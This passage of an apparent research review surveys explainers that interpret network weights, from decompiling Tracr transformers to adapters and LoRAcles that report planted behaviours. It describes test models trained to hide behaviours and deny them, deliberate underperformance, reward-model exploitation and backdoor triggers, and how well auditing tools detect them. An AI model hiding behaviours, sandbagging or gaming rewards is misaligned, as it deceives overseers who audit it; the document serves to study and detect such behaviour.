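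One baseline used no tool or language model. It sampled decision trees that fitted the ten known decisions and took a majority vote among them. It was right 77.1% of the time for models without explanations and 78.5% for models with false ones, almost level with RelP. This was possible because its design assumed, correctly, that every rule was a tree. An explainer trained on hundreds of planted rules can also learn such regularities, which would partly account for a high score on more rules of the same kind.

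### Recovering a program from weights

Researchers can train an explainer on compiled networks, using labels that describe a mechanism and are correct by construction. According to *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Langosco and colleagues trained models to write RASP code from the weights of Tracr networks. Baker (2023) tried this with three kinds of network in *Inverse Tracr*, a master's thesis that Langosco supervised. The first kind came straight from the compiler. For the second, Baker compressed the activations into fewer dimensions, so that variables no longer had their own dimensions. The third and most natural kind started from random weights and learned to match the output of every block of a compiled network.

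| Target networks | Tokens correct | Programs with at least 90% of tokens correct | Programs entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 73% | 13% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 66% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Trained from scratch | 60% | 0.2% | 0% |

Accuracy fell as the networks became more natural, but Baker also had less training data for the more natural ones (71,000 networks trained from scratch, compared with 150,000 compressed networks). Each row is for a separate explainer, trained and tested on the same kind of network, so the results don't show whether an explainer trained on compiled networks works on trained ones.

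Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, got much better results on compiled networks with about 533,000 training examples and an explainer that took its previous tokens into account when generating each new one. The explainer reproduced 26% of the programs exactly, and 73% of the programs it generated gave the same outputs as the originals.

The gap between those two figures is hard to interpret. Some differences are harmless. In one case, the explainer and the original used different formulas to make numbers non-negative, but the numbers were never negative. In other cases, the explainer may have written a different algorithm that produces the same results and would receive a perfect score if judged only on outputs.

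Thurnherr and Riesen's data could help separate these cases. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, but only about 5% had the same code as another program. Researchers could take pairs of programs with the same outputs but different code, and check whether the explainer writes the right program for each. They would first have to remove pairs that differ only trivially and pairs that compile to the same weights.

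### Explaining what fine-tuning changed

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained explainers on planted behaviours. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model. Each version brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with a secret code. They trained one small set of weight changes, called an adapter, on 4,660 of them. When they added the adapter to a fine-tuned model, the model could answer the question "What topic have you been trained on?"

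On the 100 held-out topics, Qwen3-4B's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the truth with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code. As with the invented people in PersonaQA, the model could not have answered from general knowledge, because the topic was a fact about one fine-tuned model.

The topic adapter did not transfer to another kind of planted change. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to report the headline behind the news stories a model had learned. It scored 4.22 on news but 1.22 on topics, and the topic adapter scored 1.25 on news. The two low scores were close to those without any adapter.

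Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the three-digit code instead of the topic. For each of five models, it got none of 100 cases right. They suggest that naming the topic is easier because the model only has to trigger a version of the behaviour, while naming the code requires working backwards from whatever detects it. If so, the topic adapter may succeed by self-simulation, in which the model starts to represent a topic such as basketball and the adapter turns that into an answer. The code is closer to the mechanism, since it determines when the behaviour occurs. But a network can recognise a code without storing it in a readable form, so the failure may be due more to the difficulty of the question than to a fault in the explainer.

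*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) achieved much broader transfer with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and more varied planted behaviours, such as harmful role-play and deliberately poor performance. The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained to deny them. An investigating agent identified 59% of the behaviours when it could use the adapter, compared with 53% using the next-best tool.

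The reports were still mostly about behaviour. Nine further models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter often revealed their compliance but never the cipher. Another model had learned to exploit a reward model's biases. The adapter revealed 16 of the 52 planted behaviours but never the aim behind them, which was to get a high score.

Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that such adapters can memorise their training models. The training loss fell below 0.01 within 300 steps, while performance on AuditBench peaked early and then declined slightly. To counter this, they averaged the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models and trained the adapter to describe both behaviours. This raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

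The averaging also helped on ordinary language tasks, especially when the test models had been fine-tuned with settings not used for the training models, such as a different learning rate. So the original adapter had probably relied in part on traces of how its training models were made. The test was also lenient because every test task's description had appeared in training, attached to a different model, so an adapter could do well by matching new weights to a task from training.

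*LoRAcles* (2026) describes explainers that take a model's weight changes as input instead of being added to the model. The developers fine-tuned up to 100,000 models on small sets of ordinary documents and trained the explainers to answer questions about those documents. They didn't have to invent behaviours to plant, so the training data depended less on their own ideas. The explainers transferred to AuditBench, where they outperformed earlier tools, and had some success at naming triggers that depend on a prompt's meaning. However, their answers include false details. They also report only the most prominent changes, so they are less useful for models whose training changed many things at once.

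The model card for a version of *LoRAcle* for Qwen3-Coder-30B includes a control that tests whether the explainer uses the weights it receives. The explainer's loss was lowest with the right model's weights, higher with random input and highest with another model's weights. It therefore uses the weights, but the control doesn't show what information it takes from them.

### Mechanisms or the designer's distribution

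An explainer can depend on a model's weights and still rely on a by-product of how the designer built the model. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, could see this happen because they knew the exact computation. They gave a language model the weights of a tiny transformer, along with a vector $h$ from inside it, and trained it to predict the result of this step:

$$h_{\text{out}} = h + W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 h)$$

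GELU is a fixed function applied to each number. The explainer's accuracy stopped at 45%. A simple classifier that used only $h$ and ignored both weight matrices reached 45.1%, so the explainer had evidently found the same shortcut. If the formula had been unknown, 45% among ten classes might have looked like partial success at reading the weights. Kabra and colleagues then had the explainer do one matrix multiplication at a time and left the other operations to ordinary code. Accuracy on new transformers rose to 99%.

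Kabra and colleagues also trained an explainer to answer questions about harmless oddities in the weights of networks without backdoors. They then used its answers to detect backdoors, which make a network misbehave when a trigger appears. The explainer's AUC was 0.89 when the trigger was the first token but 0.74 when it was the last, because the signal then largely bypassed the attention weights that the explainer had learned to use. They conclude that the explainer detects statistical correlates of backdoors, not the backdoor mechanism.

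The adapters and LoRAcles have learned more than a list of planted behaviours, since they can name topics and habits that were not in their training data. How well they generalise seems to depend on the variety of that data. Goel and colleagues found almost no transfer between two narrow settings, while the broader mixture used by Shenoy and colleagues generalised to new kinds of behaviour. But the labels in these studies name a behaviour or the content of a document, never the internal steps that produce the output, so even a perfect score would show only that the explainer had learned to read behaviour from weights. Only the program-recovering explainers learned from descriptions of a mechanism, and their target models were tiny.

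### Two models with the same outputs

If two models give the same outputs but compute them differently, an explainer can tell them apart only by using their internals. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built suitable models for another purpose. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six hand-written algorithms sort the list and compare it with the numbers 1 to 10 in order. The other two look for repeats by counting, which is enough because a list of ten numbers without repeats must contain all ten. Sun and Toneva made 100 networks for each algorithm, varying the architecture and weights, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate.

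Suppose researchers choose sorting and counting networks from this collection and keep only the lists on which they all agree. They train an explainer on other networks from the collection, with labels from an automatic method, and ask it how each chosen network decides. Suppose also that the method makes a predictable error. It describes shallow networks correctly but says that every deep network sorts. The possible explainers would then answer as follows:

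| Explainer | Shallow sorter | Shallow counter | Deep sorter | Deep counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the method | Sorts | Counts | Sorts | Sorts |
| Uses only the lists, the outputs and its own knowledge | Sorts | Sorts | Sorts | Sorts |
| Tracks the mechanism | Sorts | Counts | Sorts | Counts |

The explainer in the middle row could equally output "counts", as long as it gives the same answer for all four networks. The deep counter distinguishes an explainer that copies the method from one that tracks the mechanism. The shallow counter is also needed, because without it an explainer that always outputs "sorts" would look like one that copies the method.

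An explainer could also pass the test by recognising a property that correlates with the algorithm. If networks that sort tend to be larger, for instance, the explainer could identify them by size alone. Researchers should therefore match the networks for size and depth, and vary everything else that doesn't affect the algorithm.

Even then, the explainer might identify the type of network without having learned how it works. Sun and Toneva devised a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to tell two algorithms apart by the similarity of their networks' activations. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. A program could use such similarities to separate sorters from counters without describing either algorithm. Researchers could make this shortcut harder to use by leaving one algorithm out of training and asking the explainer to predict the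 results of particular patches as well as name the algorithm. No one seems to have run this test on a trained explainer.

### Transfer to naturally trained models

Success on such pairs would still be far from success on a language model. Thurnherr and Riesen's explainer was about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiled, and the transformers Kabra and colleagues used had only about 2,000 parameters.

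A sensible next step would be to train an explainer on compiled networks and test it, without further training, on networks that learned the same algorithms by gradient descent. Baker's third kind of network would be suitable. Later tests could add networks that perform several tasks at once and networks that use algorithms the explainer wasn't trained on.

For some small trained networks, researchers can now get a reasonable description of the mechanism to test explainers against. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a trained transformer as a RASP program, then use interventions to find a small part of the program that is sufficient. They often recovered simple programs from transformers that could handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. The description again comes from an interpretability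 method, but researchers can run the program and compare it with the network.

Larger models offer at least one natural pair. GPT-2 and Pythia can both complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, but earlier research found that they use different circuits to do it. On Sun and Toneva's score, models within each family averaged 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 across the two families. An explainer trained on compiled networks should therefore give different accounts of GPT-2 and Pythia. *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability* proposes a similar test for Activation Oracles. That test would take its correct answers from conventional interpretability research, so it could be no more reliable than that research.

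People also want explainers of fine-tuning to report behaviours that the model had before the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues tested this by training new adapters on a base model that already had a hidden behaviour. The adapters reported it in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training, so some of the ability transfers. But researchers had planted these behaviours too, and a behaviour that emerges gradually during ordinary training may be harder to report.

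### Whether there is one correct mechanism

These tests assume that a network has a single correct mechanistic description. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that casts doubt on this. Several algorithms can fit the same circuit, and several circuits can fit the same algorithm, so searching for either does not lead to a unique answer.

In 2025, Sutter and colleagues raised a more radical problem with causal abstraction, a common standard for judging whether an algorithm describes a network. An algorithm meets the standard if researchers can map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that patching an activation has the same effect as changing the matching variable. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. They also found perfect matches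 for language models with random weights, which could not do the task. This can happen because activations usually preserve the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can carry out the algorithm itself.

The usual reply is to restrict the map, for example to linear functions, and to fix it before testing. Researchers can then rank explanations by how well they predict the results of interventions. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be a set of interventions, $y_M(i)$ the network's output after intervention $i$, and $\hat y_E(i)$ the output that explanation $E$ predicts. The score is

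$$S(E) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_E(i) = y_M(i)\big]$$

Two explanations of a sorting network for lists of three numbers, each from 1 to 3, predict the same answer for every list. In one, the network sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, 3. In the other, it sorts the list and checks that no two neighbours are equal. But their predictions differ if researchers run the network on 3, 1, 2, which it stores in sorted order as 1, 2, 3, and replace the stored 1 with a 3 from a run on 3, 3, 3. The stored list becomes 3, 2, 3. A network that compares it with 1, 2, 3 will answer "no", and one that checks for equal neighbours will find none and answer "yes".

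The ranking depends on which interventions the researchers include, because the test can't distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions for all of them. A sorting network never stores 3, 2, 3 in normal use, so someone interested only in normal use could reasonably treat the two explanations as equally good. A patch can also activate a pathway that the network doesn't otherwise use, as Makelov and colleagues showed.

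"Tracking the mechanism" therefore has to be defined for a particular level of detail and set of interventions. At that level, the explainer's answers should correctly predict what the interventions do, even where the method's labels imply something else. The answers should also differ between two models that respond differently to those interventions, even if the models' ordinary outputs are the same. An explainer that distinguishes sorters from counters and predicts how each responds to patches could meet this standard for which algorithm a model uses, but fail it for how a sorter checks its list.
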